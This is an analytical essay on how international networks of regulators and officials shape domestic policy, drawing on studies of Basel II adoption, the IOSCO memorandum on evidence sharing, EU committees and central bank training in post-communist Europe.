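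The adoption figures suggest that most supervisors used their own judgment. The average country outside the Committee adopted fewer than four components out of ten, usually the simple ones, and countries with deeper financial sectors and larger banks adopted more. Even a standard that suits local banks badly can be useful for dealing with foreign supervisors. Vietnamese regulators wanted Basel II partly as a "common language" with the home authorities of the foreign banks they were letting in.

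International policymakers increasingly advise developing countries to adopt only the parts of the standards that suit them. Jones and Zeitz think this advice is well meant but underestimates how much reputation and business a supervisor can lose by following it. They would rather reform the standards, and the way they are set, to better reflect the interests of countries outside the Committee.

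## Securities regulators and the agreement to share evidence

Jones and Zeitz compared countries' bank rules in single years, so they could not follow an agency over time as its partners changed their rules one by one. The record is better for securities regulators, who supervise trading in shares, bonds and derivatives. Since 2002, more than a hundred of them have signed the same agreement to help with one another's investigations, each on a known date. Many had already signed bilateral agreements with one another.

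The agreement belongs to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which has over 200 members from over 130 jurisdictions, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Van der Heijden (2020), in *Transnational networks and domestic agencies*, describes IOSCO as having a limited budget and staff, no treaty basis and few formal means of enforcement. Its members meet in working groups, at training programmes and at a yearly conference. IOSCO wants every securities regulator to join, unlike the Basel Committee, which keeps its membership small.

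### What signatories promise

Suppose someone in one country buys shares on a tip from a company director, using a broker in a second country and an account held by a company registered in a third. The regulator at home cannot order a foreign bank to hand over its records, so she cannot take her investigation further without help from abroad.

Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), which is not legally binding, she can write to the regulators of the other two countries. They should give her what they have on file and obtain what they do not, including records of the trade, of money moving through bank accounts, and of who really owns the company. They should also question witnesses for her. They may not refuse on the grounds that the trade would have been legal in their own country. They may refuse if helping would break their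 own law, if they are already prosecuting the same person over the same facts, or on grounds of public or essential national interest, but they have to give reasons.

Before signing, each applicant has to show that its country's laws allow all this, which is the hard part. It answers nine questions and attaches the statutes. According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers ask whether bank secrecy stops the regulator from seeing account records or sending them abroad. They also ask whether the regulator can find out who is behind a company, even one whose shares belong to whoever holds the certificates, and whether firms must keep their records (five years is the norm). Some countries let a regulator help a foreign counterpart only if the regulator has its own case, or forbid the counterpart to use the evidence in a criminal trial. An applicant with such laws may need its legislature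 to change them before it can sign. In the meantime it can be listed in Appendix B, with members that have committed to seeking the change.

Officials of other regulators read the applications, and the chairs of three IOSCO committees decide. They check what the applicant has the legal power to do, not how helpful it has been in the past. Once an agency has signed, its colleagues can judge its conduct quite well, because an agency that asks for bank records finds out whether they arrive. Bank supervisors seldom get such a direct view of one another's work. Requests are confidential, so at first only the agency that asked knows about an unhelpful answer, but it can complain to a monitoring group made up of all the signatories. That group can recommend a full peer review, a public notice or expulsion from the agreement.

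Regulators do use the memorandum. They made 520 requests in 2006 and more than 1,600 in 2010, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU ten years of enhancing cross border enforcement cooperation* (2012). Requests per signatory rose from roughly 15 to 23 over the same period. In one case, six foreign regulators helped their Australian colleagues secure a former fund manager's insider trading conviction in less than seven months. By 2021 the yearly total had passed 5,500, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation* (2022). It therefore seems unlikely that most agencies signed only for show, though the totals could easily hide a few that did.

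### Choosing partners and being influenced by them

Van der Heijden and Schalk (2019), in *Network relationships and standard adoption*, followed 104 agencies year by year from 2002 to 2015 to test whether regulators signed the agreement because their partners had. They counted two agencies as partners if the two had signed a bilateral memorandum with each other, since negotiating one takes a good deal of contact. There were 300 of these memoranda in 2002 and 663 in 2015, so the average agency went from about six partners to about thirteen.

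A simple comparison of signing dates could not show whether agencies influenced their partners or had become partners because they were already keen to cooperate.

Van der Heijden and Schalk therefore used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which jointly simulates how agencies choose partners and whether they sign the multilateral memorandum. At each step, one agency may propose a bilateral agreement, which the other agency has to accept, or sign the memorandum. The probability of each change depends on which agencies have signed and which are linked at that moment. The researchers look for the weights that make the simulated histories resemble the real one. One set of weights describes how agencies choose partners, and another describes how quickly they sign.

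In 2002–2007, agencies were less likely to conclude a bilateral agreement with a partner that had signed the memorandum (estimate −0.889, standard error 0.338), and even less likely if both had signed (−1.259, standard error 0.305). The first set of weights therefore gives no sign that signatories sought one another out in this period. This makes sense because the memorandum serves many of the same purposes as a bilateral agreement. Neither estimate was significant for 2007–2011, and the researchers had to drop both terms for 2011–2015 because the model did not produce stable estimates.

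The model is less able to rule out causes that partners share. Agencies with the same administrative tradition were more likely to become partners, and they may also have had similar laws to amend. A regional body might have urged all its members to sign in the same year. The researchers controlled for EU membership, but not for any other region, when they estimated how quickly agencies signed. Their other controls were market size, the agency's independence, its activity in IOSCO's working groups, whether it sat on the committee that then took IOSCO's main decisions, and its total number of bilateral agreements. The number of bilateral agreements matters because an agency with many foreign cases would need both those agreements and the memorandum.

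They also wanted to know whether agencies responded to their partners in general or mainly to the best-connected ones, which they took to be the powerful ones. For this they used two measures:

exposure = (partners that have signed) ÷ (all partners)

pull of central agencies = sum of the bilateral agreements held by each partner that has signed

Two regulators might each have ten partners, five of which have signed, so both have an exposure of 0.5. If the first regulator's five signatories hold 4 agreements each and the second's hold 30 each, the second measure is 20 for the first regulator and 150 for the second. The second regulator should sign sooner if well-connected agencies push others into signing. If only the share of partners that have signed matters, there should be no difference.

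### What the estimates mean

| | 2002–2007 | 2007–2011 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that had signed by the end of the period | 41% | 73% | 97% |
| Estimate for exposure (standard error) | 2.117 (0.954) | 3.328 (1.292) | −1.402 (0.841), not significant |
| Rate of signing after exposure rises by 0.3 | 1.9 times as high | 2.7 times as high | No clear effect |
| Estimate for the pull of central agencies | −0.005 (0.007), not significant | −0.022 (0.014), not significant | Fixed at zero |

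The exposure estimates are on a logarithmic scale. To turn one into a change in the rate of signing, we multiply it by the rise in exposure and take the exponential:

change in rate = e^(estimate × rise in exposure)

Van der Heijden and Schalk give the example of a rise of 0.3, which would occur if three more of a regulator's ten partners signed. Using the first period's estimate, this would multiply the regulator's rate of signing by e^(2.117 × 0.3), or about 1.9. A 5% chance of signing in a given year would become about 9%. In 2007–2011, the same three signatures would have multiplied the rate by about 2.7.

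These are large effects, but the estimates are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the first one runs from an increase of under 10% to a rate 3.3 times as high, and for the second from about 1.3 to 5.8 times. The data therefore do not show that partners mattered more after the financial crisis began than before it. The fall between the second period and the third is a different matter. It is about three times its own standard error, if we treat the two estimates as independent, and the third estimate is the most precise of the three. (The comparison is rough, because the model for the last period leaves out some terms.)

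The pull of central agencies had no detectable effect in either of the first two periods. Van der Heijden and Schalk conclude that peer influence explains the spread of the memorandum better than power does, but their measure is too limited to support this. The number of bilateral agreements shows only how well connected an agency is. The American regulator's power comes largely from the size of the market it controls, and companies that want to raise money in New York would have to deal with it even if it had no bilateral agreements. The researchers controlled for the size of each agency's own market in the first period, but not for the size of its partners' markets. Their results would not reveal pressure that a large regulator applied equally to partners and non-partners.

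The study's 104 agencies also all come from the list of those that had signed by 2016, so it can explain when an agency signed but not whether it did. IOSCO counted 125 members in 2013 that had signed or were supposed to, but there were only 109 signatories in 2016, so the sample probably leaves out more than a dozen agencies that held out. If those agencies also had many partners that had signed, including them would have lowered the estimates.

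### Deadlines, a public list and lost votes

By 2013, IOSCO's leaders had lost patience with the members that had not signed. On 28 February they published a list of them. It had 28 names, against 97 signatories. A resolution by IOSCO (2013) then set out what these members would lose, and when:

- from 30 September 2013, the right to nominate candidates for leadership posts;
- from 31 March 2014, any leadership posts they already held;
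- from 30 June 2014, their places on policy committees;
- from 30 September 2014, their votes.

The resolution also advised other members to consider taking precautions with firms linked to the countries on the list. Besides setting penalties, it promised technical and political help to any member trying to qualify.

Van der Heijden and Schalk think these measures may explain why partners stopped mattering in the third period. In their account, relationships between agencies lead regulators to adopt a standard in its early years, when they are unsure what signing involves, and pressure from the organisation does so once most have signed.

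The dates support only part of this. Of the 25 agencies in the data that signed in 2012–2015, 15 did so in 2012, before IOSCO had published the list or taken away any votes. Only ten signed in the next three years, when the penalties were being introduced or were in force. The penalties themselves cannot have caused the 2012 signatures, but the prospect of them might have. In 2010 IOSCO had set 1 January 2013 as the deadline for applications from members on the Appendix B list, and in May 2012 it announced that it would publish a list of non-signatories and might curb their influence.

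Formal pressure also began well before the third period. In 2005 IOSCO made signing a condition for new members, and it later threatened to extend the condition to existing members from 2010. Fourteen agencies signed in 2009, the most in any year between 2003 and 2012. The two busiest years after the initial rush both came just before a deadline, and one of them falls in the period when partners seem to have had the most influence. A deadline that applies to everyone can lead agencies in general to sign sooner, but it does not explain why those with more signatories among their partners signed first. Peer influence and formal pressure probably both led agencies to sign in 2007–2011.

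Partners' influence may also have vanished after 2011 for a reason unrelated to penalties. The regulators most easily swayed by their partners had presumably signed by then. Those left either did not much care or could not sign, so another colleague's signature would not have moved them.

Many did lack the means to sign. Regulators in emerging markets told IOSCO in 2007 that they had trouble meeting the requirements, though some also said they had little cross-border business to police and saw no need to sign. Mondo Visione reports that the 2012 measures were meant to help non-signatories overcome obstacles in their own governments and legislatures. Colleagues' disapproval is of little use to a regulator who has failed for years to get a bank secrecy law amended, but she can show a public list to the finance minister.

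Most of the penalties were a formal kind of peer influence. The advice about precautions could lose a country's firms business, but the other penalties took away posts, committee seats and votes. A respected official gets much the same things from her colleagues informally, and a regulator who did not value them would have lost little. IOSCO tied a loss of standing to one visible act and set dates for it. Its members evidently thought informal disapproval was not enough, since after eleven years more than a fifth of those expected to sign had not done so.

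### Powerful regulators and insider trading

An earlier study, Bach and Newman's *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010), gives much more weight to power. It examined rules against insider trading in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006, and found that a country was more likely to adopt such rules if its regulator had direct ties to powerful regulators. IOSCO membership was instead associated with a greater likelihood of enforcing the rules after adopting them.

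The findings about power may not conflict as much as they seem to. Bach and Newman looked at ties to powerful regulators, while van der Heijden and Schalk looked at ties to well-connected ones, and an agency can be powerful without being well connected, or the reverse. The standards also differ. Every signatory of the memorandum gains a source of evidence when another agency signs, so there is less need for pressure to join. A ban on insider trading mostly changes what people may do in the country that adopts it, and a government that doesn't much want one might well wait until a more powerful regulator asks for it.

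The result on enforcement is more relevant to the question of standing. Enforcing a rule is harder than adopting it, as the bank capital standards showed, and here the forum where regulators meet is associated with enforcement. Colleagues can also see enforcement in this field, because prosecutions for insider trading are usually public, unlike a bank examiner's decision to let a bad loan pass. An official who wanted the respect of other securities regulators would therefore have reason to bring cases.

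But a selection effect could explain the result even though enforcement followed membership, since a government can join an organisation as part of a plan to prosecute people the following year. IOSCO membership is also a crude measure of contact because, as Van der Heijden and Schalk object, it treats all members alike, although some are in constant touch with their colleagues and others hardly at all.

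### Learning, emulation and convenience

Neither study can distinguish learning from emulation, and Jones and Zeitz could not either. If seven of a regulator's ten partners have signed the memorandum, her exposure is 0.7 whether they have convinced her that it works or she only wants to stop having to explain why her agency hasn't signed, so the model predicts the same rate of signing in both cases. Van der Heijden and Schalk accept this and treat their result as evidence for the two together. Bach and Newman's result on enforcement has the same problem, because IOSCO members receive advice on how to bring cases and also work among colleagues who expect them to bring cases.

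Partners can also speed up a signature in more practical ways, such as by lending staff who know which statutes to amend. The memorandum is also more useful to an agency once the partners it most often needs evidence from have signed, so a regulator might wait for them even if it didn't care about their opinion and had nothing to learn from them. This explanation is weaker because the agency, by definition, already had bilateral agreements with these partners. It cannot be dismissed, however, because the memorandum requires more of them than most bilateral agreements did.

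Figures on what each agency did after signing would help to separate the motives, which totals for all signatories cannot do. A regulator who signed because she had learned that the memorandum was useful should soon send requests of her own. One who signed to be seen on the list would answer her colleagues' requests promptly, because they would notice if she did not, but might send few herself.

How far the results apply elsewhere is also uncertain. Van der Heijden and Schalk call the memorandum "somewhat of a most-likely case" for network influence, because signing it burdens a country's markets less than adopting a capital standard does. Van der Heijden acknowledges that the finding may hold only for agreements of this type or only for securities regulation, though he expects similar patterns wherever regulators need evidence from abroad.

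IOSCO has since created the conditions for another test. In March 2017 it introduced an enhanced memorandum with stronger powers, which, as the Securities and Futures Commission's *IOSCO EMMOU* explains, include obtaining auditors' working papers and compelling people to attend interviews. Members have to sign one of the two versions, and IOSCO is encouraging those with the original to upgrade. The new version has spread more slowly than the original. It had 30 signatories once Kenya, Malaysia and Spain signed in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The original had more than 60 after a similar period.

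Part of the difference must be due to the extra powers, which many regulators can get only from their legislatures. But members that stay with the original agreement still meet IOSCO's requirement, so the timing of upgrades should be better evidence of partners' influence than the signatures of 2009 and 2012. If members whose partners upgraded early also tend to upgrade sooner, a threat to their membership is unlikely to be the reason.

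## Diplomats and experts in European Union committees

The studies of bank supervisors and securities regulators infer peer influence from published rules and signing dates, without direct observation of the officials at work. Researchers have studied officials much more closely in Brussels, where civil servants from every member state of the European Union negotiate laws with the same foreign colleagues week after week. They have much better evidence of changes in how officials negotiate than of changes in what officials want or what their governments do.

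Several of the main studies appeared in a 2005 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In its introduction, *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, Jeffrey Checkel asks whether officials who fit in do so out of calculation, because they are playing a role, or out of conviction.

### The ambassadors' committee

Each member state keeps an ambassador and a deputy ambassador to the EU in Brussels. They prepare the meetings of the Council, in which national ministers adopt EU laws. The ambassadors and deputies meet separately each week, as the two halves of the Committee of Permanent Representatives, known as Coreper. Only ministers can make formal decisions, but when Coreper agrees on a text, they normally pass it without discussion at the start of their next session.

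Lewis (2005) based *The Janus Face of Brussels* on 118 interviews, conducted between 1996 and 2003, with ambassadors, deputies, their advisers and other regular participants. The setting he describes is about as favourable to peer pressure as any that governments have created. Members stay for five years on average, and some for more than ten. They hold lunches without notes or interpreters. Experts from the national ministries, whom one official called "spies", cannot attend the meetings.

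Lewis found five informal rules. Members return favours, though not necessarily at once. They speak frankly and trust one another to keep confidences. They try to understand one another's difficulties at home. They seek consensus even when a majority could outvote the rest. They also compromise, which includes quietly dropping a demand when they have failed to convince the others.

An ambassador who ignores these rules faces no formal penalty, but he loses influence. Members told Lewis that someone who just reads out his instructions is soon left out of the real discussion. One recalled that his country had "acted tough" when it was new and had not cared whether the others liked it. It later became known as a country others could turn to for a compromise, which evidently pleased him.

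Lewis concludes that members follow the rules partly because doing so earns them influence with their colleagues, which is close to the claim that officials act to keep their colleagues' respect. However, a respected ambassador can also get more for his own country, so even a government that cared nothing for foreign opinion would want its ambassador to behave well in Coreper. Lewis accepts that calculation and a sense of what is proper are hard to separate here.

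### Getting better instructions from home

Ambassadors sometimes receive instructions that they know their colleagues will never accept. One told Lewis that his finance minister needed certain arguments on the record to satisfy interest groups at home. The ambassador would present the arguments, then drop them when nobody supported them.

An ambassador who wants his instructions changed can ask the chair for permission to report fierce opposition from all the other delegations. The others sometimes exaggerate their opposition to help him. Another ambassador said that he had to show his capital "a black eye" to get new instructions, and that asking Coreper for one was standard practice.

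This helps with the last of the five links, an official's discretion at home, because colleagues give the ambassador evidence to use against his own ministry. It also makes written records less reliable as evidence of peer pressure. A historian who read the ambassador's report would see an isolated delegate under attack, and might never learn that he had asked for the attack.

Ministries at home suspect their diplomats of disloyalty. Dietrich von Kyaw, Germany's permanent representative (*ständiger Vertreter*) to the EU from 1993 to 1999, joked that people in his own capital called him the *ständiger Verräter*, or permanent traitor.

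### Who may vote in local elections

Lewis's main case is a 1994 law that lets EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the EU they live. It gave new rights to about 5.3 million people. Most member states had to amend their constitutions to apply it, and any member state could block it because the Council had to be unanimous. The Maastricht Treaty had set a deadline of 31 December 1994. Several governments told their ambassadors to settle the matter in Coreper and keep it away from the press.

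By the autumn, nearly half of the ambassadors had instructions to ask for special treatment. Each exception would weaken the new right, so they had to agree on which ones were justified.

| Delegation | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | A minimum period of residence, because nearly 30% of its potential voters were citizens of other EU countries | Coreper agreed, for any state where the share exceeds 20% |
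| Denmark | To keep its rule that foreigners may vote after three years' residence | Denmark dropped the request |
| France | To restrict local offices that take part in electing the French Senate | Coreper agreed |
| France | A 20% cap on seats for other EU citizens in places where they exceeded 20% of voters | France dropped the request |
| Greece | An exemption like Luxembourg's for individual localities | Greece sounded out others but never made the request in Coreper |
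| Austria | The same | The chair rebuffed it |
| Belgium | An exemption for some municipalities, to protect the balance between language communities | Coreper agreed |

Austria raised its request twice. Nobody replied the first time. The second time, its ambassador asked for the logical argument against it. Von Kyaw, who was chairing because Germany held the Council presidency, answered sharply, "I don't have to explain the logical case to you." Austria's diplomats reported to Vienna that the other members all wanted as few exceptions as possible, and those members heard no more about the request.

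Lewis presents this as an example of shaming and counts Austria among the delegations that could have threatened a veto. But the ministers adopted the law on 19 December 1994, and Austria joined the EU only in January 1995, so it presumably had no vote. Its retreat is therefore weak evidence about whether disapproval can restrain a government able to block a decision.

France is a much better test because it did have a veto and its Senate was pressing for the cap on seats. Five delegations, including Germany and Britain, objected strongly that a cap would violate equal treatment. According to the participants Lewis interviewed, the French ambassador came to agree with them and told his superiors in Paris that the argument for the cap was unconvincing.

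The ambassadors settled the last issue, Belgium's exemption, over lunch on 7 December. Some of them had thought it unjustified until the Belgian ambassador explained the problem. They discussed which arguments would work best with their capitals, and then each telephoned his foreign minister. France gave up its cap. Portugal's ambassador had instructions to reject any such exemption, but after a long call he and his minister agreed to abstain. One ambassador told Lewis, "we did it very much for Belgium."

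In the French case, an official's dealings with foreign colleagues seem to have changed his government's position, which is rare in this literature. It is less clear why he changed his mind. Lewis thinks the others' arguments persuaded him, which is different from wanting to keep their respect. The French government also had other reasons to give way, since it had already won its exemption for Senate elections and the treaty deadline was three weeks away. The evidence comes from interviews at least two years later with diplomats who had reason to remember themselves as open to argument.

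The case also shows what kind of conduct earns esteem in Coreper. Greece discreetly sounded out its colleagues and withdrew without embarrassing anyone, which Lewis takes as a sign that its diplomats had absorbed the committee's norms. He adds that, ironically, few specialists would call Greece a model at adopting EU norms in general. Ambassadors see one another bargain every week, but they do not see whether ministries apply the law.

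Lewis finished his interviews in 2003, the year before the EU took in ten new members. Lempp and Altenschmidt, in *Supranationalization through Socialization in the Council of the European Union*, argue that enlargement strengthened the influence of the European Commission, the presidency and the Council's own secretariat, although many researchers had expected it to make the Council more of a contest between national interests. This would fit with the committee's habits having survived enlargement, but a bigger group may simply need more help from its chair and staff.

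### What officials want

The ambassadors told Lewis that they had two loyalties, to their own state and to reaching agreement. He does not claim that they transfer their loyalty to Europe. Surveys are a better way to find out whether long exposure to foreign colleagues changes what officials think their job is.

Below Coreper, about 170 working groups of national officials went through draft laws line by line in the early 1990s. In the working paper *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers reported on interviews with 123 officials from 13 of these groups and all 12 member states of the time. Most spent over half their time on such meetings. He also studied 95 Belgians, about two thirds of whom attended only part-time and worked mainly on domestic matters. Each official rated nine statements about how to behave in the groups, on a scale from 1 to 6. Five described a supranational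 role, such as developing a common policy, and four described an intergovernmental role, such as defending the national position.

If contact with foreign colleagues changes officials' views of their job, those with the most contact should hold the most supranational views. Beyers found no systematic pattern, whether he measured contact by years of attendance, share of working time or how often a group met. In a milder version of the theory, officials add a European role to their national one. Among the Belgians, the two roles were positively correlated for part-timers (0.36) and for those who spent less than half their time on the groups (0.48), but officials with heavier involvement were less likely to combine them. However, full-timers who had previously worked in European or international settings were less attached to the intergovernmental role than those who had not, which favours the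 theory.

Officials' home countries predicted their views better. Officials were more supranational if their country's elite was pro-European, and also if the country was a founding member of the EU. Belgians were also more supranational if they had a low opinion of how their own ministries coordinated policy. Beyers suggests that vague instructions leave an official free to pursue a common European solution. One Belgian said his standing orders were to use his own judgement, help European decision-making, make no enemies and stay on good terms with everyone, so keeping the goodwill of foreign colleagues was more or less part of his instructions. Beyers and Trondal (2004) compared Belgian and Swedish officials in the working groups and also concluded that domestic institutions strongly influence how officials see their role.

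Changed attitudes should be even easier to find in the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, because its staff work for the EU and must not take instructions from any government. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed its most senior permanent officials in 1996 and 2002. She received 198 responses, with response rates of 51% in 1996 and 40% in 2002. She scored each official from 1 to 7 on support for supranational government, using two questions about whether member states or EU institutions should be central to the EU.

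Each extra year in the Commission went with an increase of 0.014 points. The time needed to move one point, from neutral to mildly supranational, is therefore:

years per point = 1 ÷ (increase per year) = 1 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 71

The standard error is also 0.014, so the true effect could be zero. It could also be about three times the estimate, and a change of one point would then take roughly 24 years. Either way, the effect is small over the length of a career.

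For the 78 officials who had joined before they were 30, the increase was 0.077 points a year, or about one point every 13 years. Hooghe reads this as a sign that the Commission can shape young recruits but not experienced ones. Generational differences may also explain some of the increase, because among officials who all started in their twenties, those with the longest service are also the oldest and joined when the European project was younger.

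The best predictor was whether an official came from a federal country. Other things being equal, officials from the least federal countries scored about 3.8 and those from the most federal about 5.7. Germans and Belgians grow up with several levels of government sharing power, and may find it natural to add another. Hooghe also stresses that years in a national civil service reduced support for supranational government, but that estimate (−0.031 a year, with a standard error of 0.019) is too imprecise to rely on.

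Careers mattered more when she asked whether the Commission should be independent of national influence, a rule that affected promotions. In 1996, officials supported this independence less if their compatriots were well organised in Brussels and could help them get ahead. The pattern had disappeared by 2002, after a fraud scandal had forced the commissioners to resign and their successors had changed the personnel rules.

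### Who goes to Brussels

A selection effect could distort all of these results, because people who like Europe may be keener to work there. Lewis interviewed newcomers as well as veterans, asked people how they had behaved when they arrived, and interviewed some of them twice. Several admitted that they had seen their colleagues as opponents at first. This supports his view that the committee changed how they negotiated, though the evidence relies heavily on their memories.

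Beyers asked officials about their earlier careers and how they had come to work on Europe. Among Belgian part-timers, 72% gave reasons such as being available or nobody else wanting the job, compared with 50% of Belgian full-timers. If enthusiasts were more likely to become full-timers, full-timers should have been more supranational even if Brussels had no effect on them. Beyers found no clear difference, which makes his result more convincing. But selection could also have hidden an effect of Brussels. Belgian full-timers more often had a background in party politics or a minister's private office, and governments may send to Brussels the people they trust most to defend the national line.

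Hooghe asked officials why they had joined the Commission. About a quarter cited the ideal of European integration, while 39% cited their careers. She also checked whether Jacques Delors, the Commission's president from 1985 to 1995, had filled senior posts with supporters of integration. His appointees were somewhat more supranational in their views than other officials, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hooghe notes that a proper test would compare officials with people who had never applied or whom the Commission had turned down. Neither she nor Beyers followed people from before they started their jobs.

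Later work has challenged the view that international organisations hardly affect their staff's beliefs. Connolly's *Values, Beliefs and Origins* (2015) did so using an online survey about the Commission. *International Institutions and Socialization* (2018) reports that Commission officials' values do change, and that the degree depends on their gender and their age when they joined. The age finding broadly matches Hooghe's result for young recruits, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to. But that finding is not encouraging for networks of national regulators, whose members usually arrive in mid-career with settled views and go home after each meeting.

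Weak effects on attitudes do not refute the claim that officials change their conduct to keep their colleagues' respect, since an official can play a role without being convinced. Coreper's ambassadors may well be doing this. For a government's policy, it matters more whether such conduct has any effect once the official returns to her own agency.

### From the meeting room to national rules

Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, looked for such an effect in the Committee of European Securities Regulators, which the EU set up in 2001. The committee brought together 29 national agencies and issued standards they were free to ignore. Members reviewed one another's progress and published scores, so colleagues could see which standards each agency had adopted. In the committee's own survey, three quarters of the agencies rated its influence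 on national regulation as high or very high.

Maggetti and Gilardi examined whether agencies at the centre of the network adopted its standards sooner. They measured the tie between each pair of agencies by adding up the years the two had served together on the committee, its board, its permanent groups and its working groups. Two agencies that shared one group for three years and another for one year had a tie of 4. An agency's centrality was the sum of its ties to all the others.

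They left open whether central agencies would adopt more. Such agencies have more say over the standards and more reason to like them, but they are also better able to resist their colleagues' pressure. The test used a 2003 standard on enforcing international accounting rules. Central agencies had adopted more of it by 2006, and the estimate (0.41, standard error 0.18) is statistically significant.

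By 2010 most of the others had caught up. Maggetti and Gilardi scored adoption from 0 to 1, and their estimates imply that:

increase from 2006 to 2010 = 0.70 − 0.65 × (score in 2006)

An agency that scored 0.2 in 2006 would gain 0.57 and reach 0.77, while one that scored 0.8 would gain 0.18 and reach 0.98. The gap between them would shrink from 0.6 to about 0.2, partly because an agency already near the maximum has little left to adopt. Still, a central position seems to have affected when agencies adopted the standard more than whether they did.

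Even the effect on timing is doubtful. The length of a country's EU membership and the size of its financial industry together account for 78% of the variation in centrality. The model of adoption omits both and controls only for the number of national bodies involved in enforcement. An agency whose country joined the EU in 2004 had less time to build ties by 2006, and probably less time to change its rules. The result may therefore reflect little more than older members' head start.

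Maggetti and Gilardi's own explanation is that central agencies receive better information, and they make no claim about esteem. They looked at four of the committee's standards together and found that the agencies that had adopted them in full included Cyprus's, although Cyprus had joined the EU only in 2004. France and Germany, both founding members, had adopted them selectively.

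## Officials trained by foreign colleagues

Most officials in the Brussels committees had learned their profession at home before they met their foreign colleagues, and years of contact changed their views very little. Contact might change officials' views more where they first learn the profession from foreign colleagues, as they did from Western central bankers in the former communist countries in the 1990s. European civil servants did something similar, on a much smaller scale, in Moroccan ministries in the 2000s.

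### How central bankers trained their new colleagues

In a communist economy, the central bank kept accounts for state-owned companies and supplied them with money. After 1989, central bank staff had to control inflation, regulate new commercial banks and, in many countries, launch a currency. Some had just left university, and others knew only planned economies. Ulan Sarbanov joined Kyrgyzstan's central bank as a young economist in 1993 and became its governor in his early thirties. Before he took the post, the president spoke with him for two hours and warned him about the corrupting influence of big money.

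In *Priests of Prosperity*, Johnson (2016) argues that an international community of central bankers deliberately turned people like Sarbanov into colleagues. She conducted more than 160 interviews with central bankers, commercial bankers, policymakers and the people who provided the training, in 17 countries and mostly between 2000 and 2014. She looks most closely at Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

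Central bankers from the rich democracies and their allies at the IMF lobbied for laws that would free the new central banks from political control. They sent advisers to work with the staff on the practical tools of central banking. They also ran courses, some at new centres such as the Joint Vienna Institute, which the IMF and several other international organisations opened in 1992. Newcomers had to be fluent in English and economics to belong to the profession.

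The teachers largely agreed that a central bank should keep prices stable and that politicians should leave it alone to do so. Many of the region's central banks later adopted inflation targeting. Such a bank announces the inflation rate it is aiming for, forecasts inflation, and raises interest rates if the forecast is too high. An economist in Bratislava who works this way can read a forecast from London and judge whether it is any good.

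Newcomers also met their peers at the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements. Epstein, in a review of *Priests of Prosperity*, says that membership of the community gave them status, expertise, a sense of purpose and foreign travel. Johnson writes in *How Central Banks Changed the World*, an article adapted from the book, that by the mid-1990s the region's central banks were legally the most independent in the world. By the turn of the century, all but the most repressive states had reasonably professional central banks. Their staff often had more in common with central bankers abroad than with other officials in their own governments.

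The claim about standing depends on five links, and this campaign supplied most of them. Courses and meetings brought officials into regular contact with foreign colleagues, who for some years must have been almost the only people able to judge their work. The shared model defined good conduct, and anyone could look up a country's inflation and interest rates. The foreign colleagues also lobbied for the independence laws that helped give officials discretion at home.

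It is harder to show that newcomers adopted the model because they wanted to be respected. Johnson writes that the established central bankers persuaded them, and newcomers who had never worked in a market economy may well have believed what experienced teachers told them about it. Persuasion and the attractions of membership probably both influenced them, and the two are hard to separate using interviews conducted years later.

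Johnson considers three other explanations: that governments wanted to attract foreign investors, that powerful states coerced them, and that they were imitating the West. She argues that none of these could have produced skilled staff and working institutions so quickly. Her argument explains how the change happened better than why, since a government could want an independent central bank to please the IMF and then send its staff on courses to help build one. Meeting the conditions for joining the EU is an obvious motive for Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, though not for Russia or Kyrgyzstan.

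Johnson's comparison with other reforms is more convincing. Investors and the IMF were pressing these countries for many reforms at once, but most of the other institutions that foreigners tried to build there turned out much worse than the central banks. Results were uneven within central banking too. Established central bankers disagreed about how a central bank should supervise commercial banks, or whether it should at all, even though the Basel Committee had been publishing standards for years. Their help with supervision was inconsistent and badly coordinated, and the financial crises of 1997–98 and 2007–08 showed how poorly banks were supervised. The trainers also cared less about supervision than about inflation, so neglect may explain part of the difference.

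Legal independence for the central bank did not by itself ensure stable prices. Epstein points out that Russia had hyperinflation after its central bank became legally independent, because the people running it did not share the commitment to stable prices that Western advisers had taken for granted.

### Prague and Budapest

The Czech National Bank adopted an inflation target in 1998 and still has one. In 2000 parliament passed a law that gave the government more say over the bank, and the Constitutional Court struck down parts of it the following year. The bank's staff may have stuck with inflation targeting because they believed in it or because their foreign colleagues did, but in this dispute they needed the court to protect the bank's independence.

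In Hungary, Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010, enough to change the constitution. *Financial nationalism and its international enablers* (Johnson and Barnes, 2014) describes how his government cut the salary of the central bank's governor, András Simor, by 75% and changed who appointed the council that set interest rates. The council had three members from inside the bank and four from outside, and the bank had chosen two of the outsiders. A new law let parliament choose all four, and from 2011 the four new members repeatedly outvoted Simor and the other two insiders to lower rates.

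Simor appealed to international norms and to the financial community abroad. The IMF and the EU took his side, with little effect. The government softened its next central bank law, passed in December 2011, only after the European Commission began legal action. Simor's foreign connections may even have hurt him at home. In 2013 the State Audit Office accused the central bank of illegally passing secret information to the IMF, and Johnson and Barnes write that nationalists may see independent central bankers as a "disloyal fifth column".

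When Simor's term ended in March 2013, Orbán replaced him with his ally György Matolcsy. Matolcsy dismissed the chief economist, the head of financial analysis and the director of research, and demoted two deputy governors. One deputy, Júlia Király, resigned and publicly denounced his policies. The bank then began lending to commercial banks at zero interest so they could lend cheaply to smaller Hungarian firms. Ban concludes in *Definancialization, financial repression and policy continuity in East Central Europe* that governments with nationalist financial plans can carry out most of them only if they have a capable state and a supportive central bank, which helps explain why Orbán wanted the bank's support.

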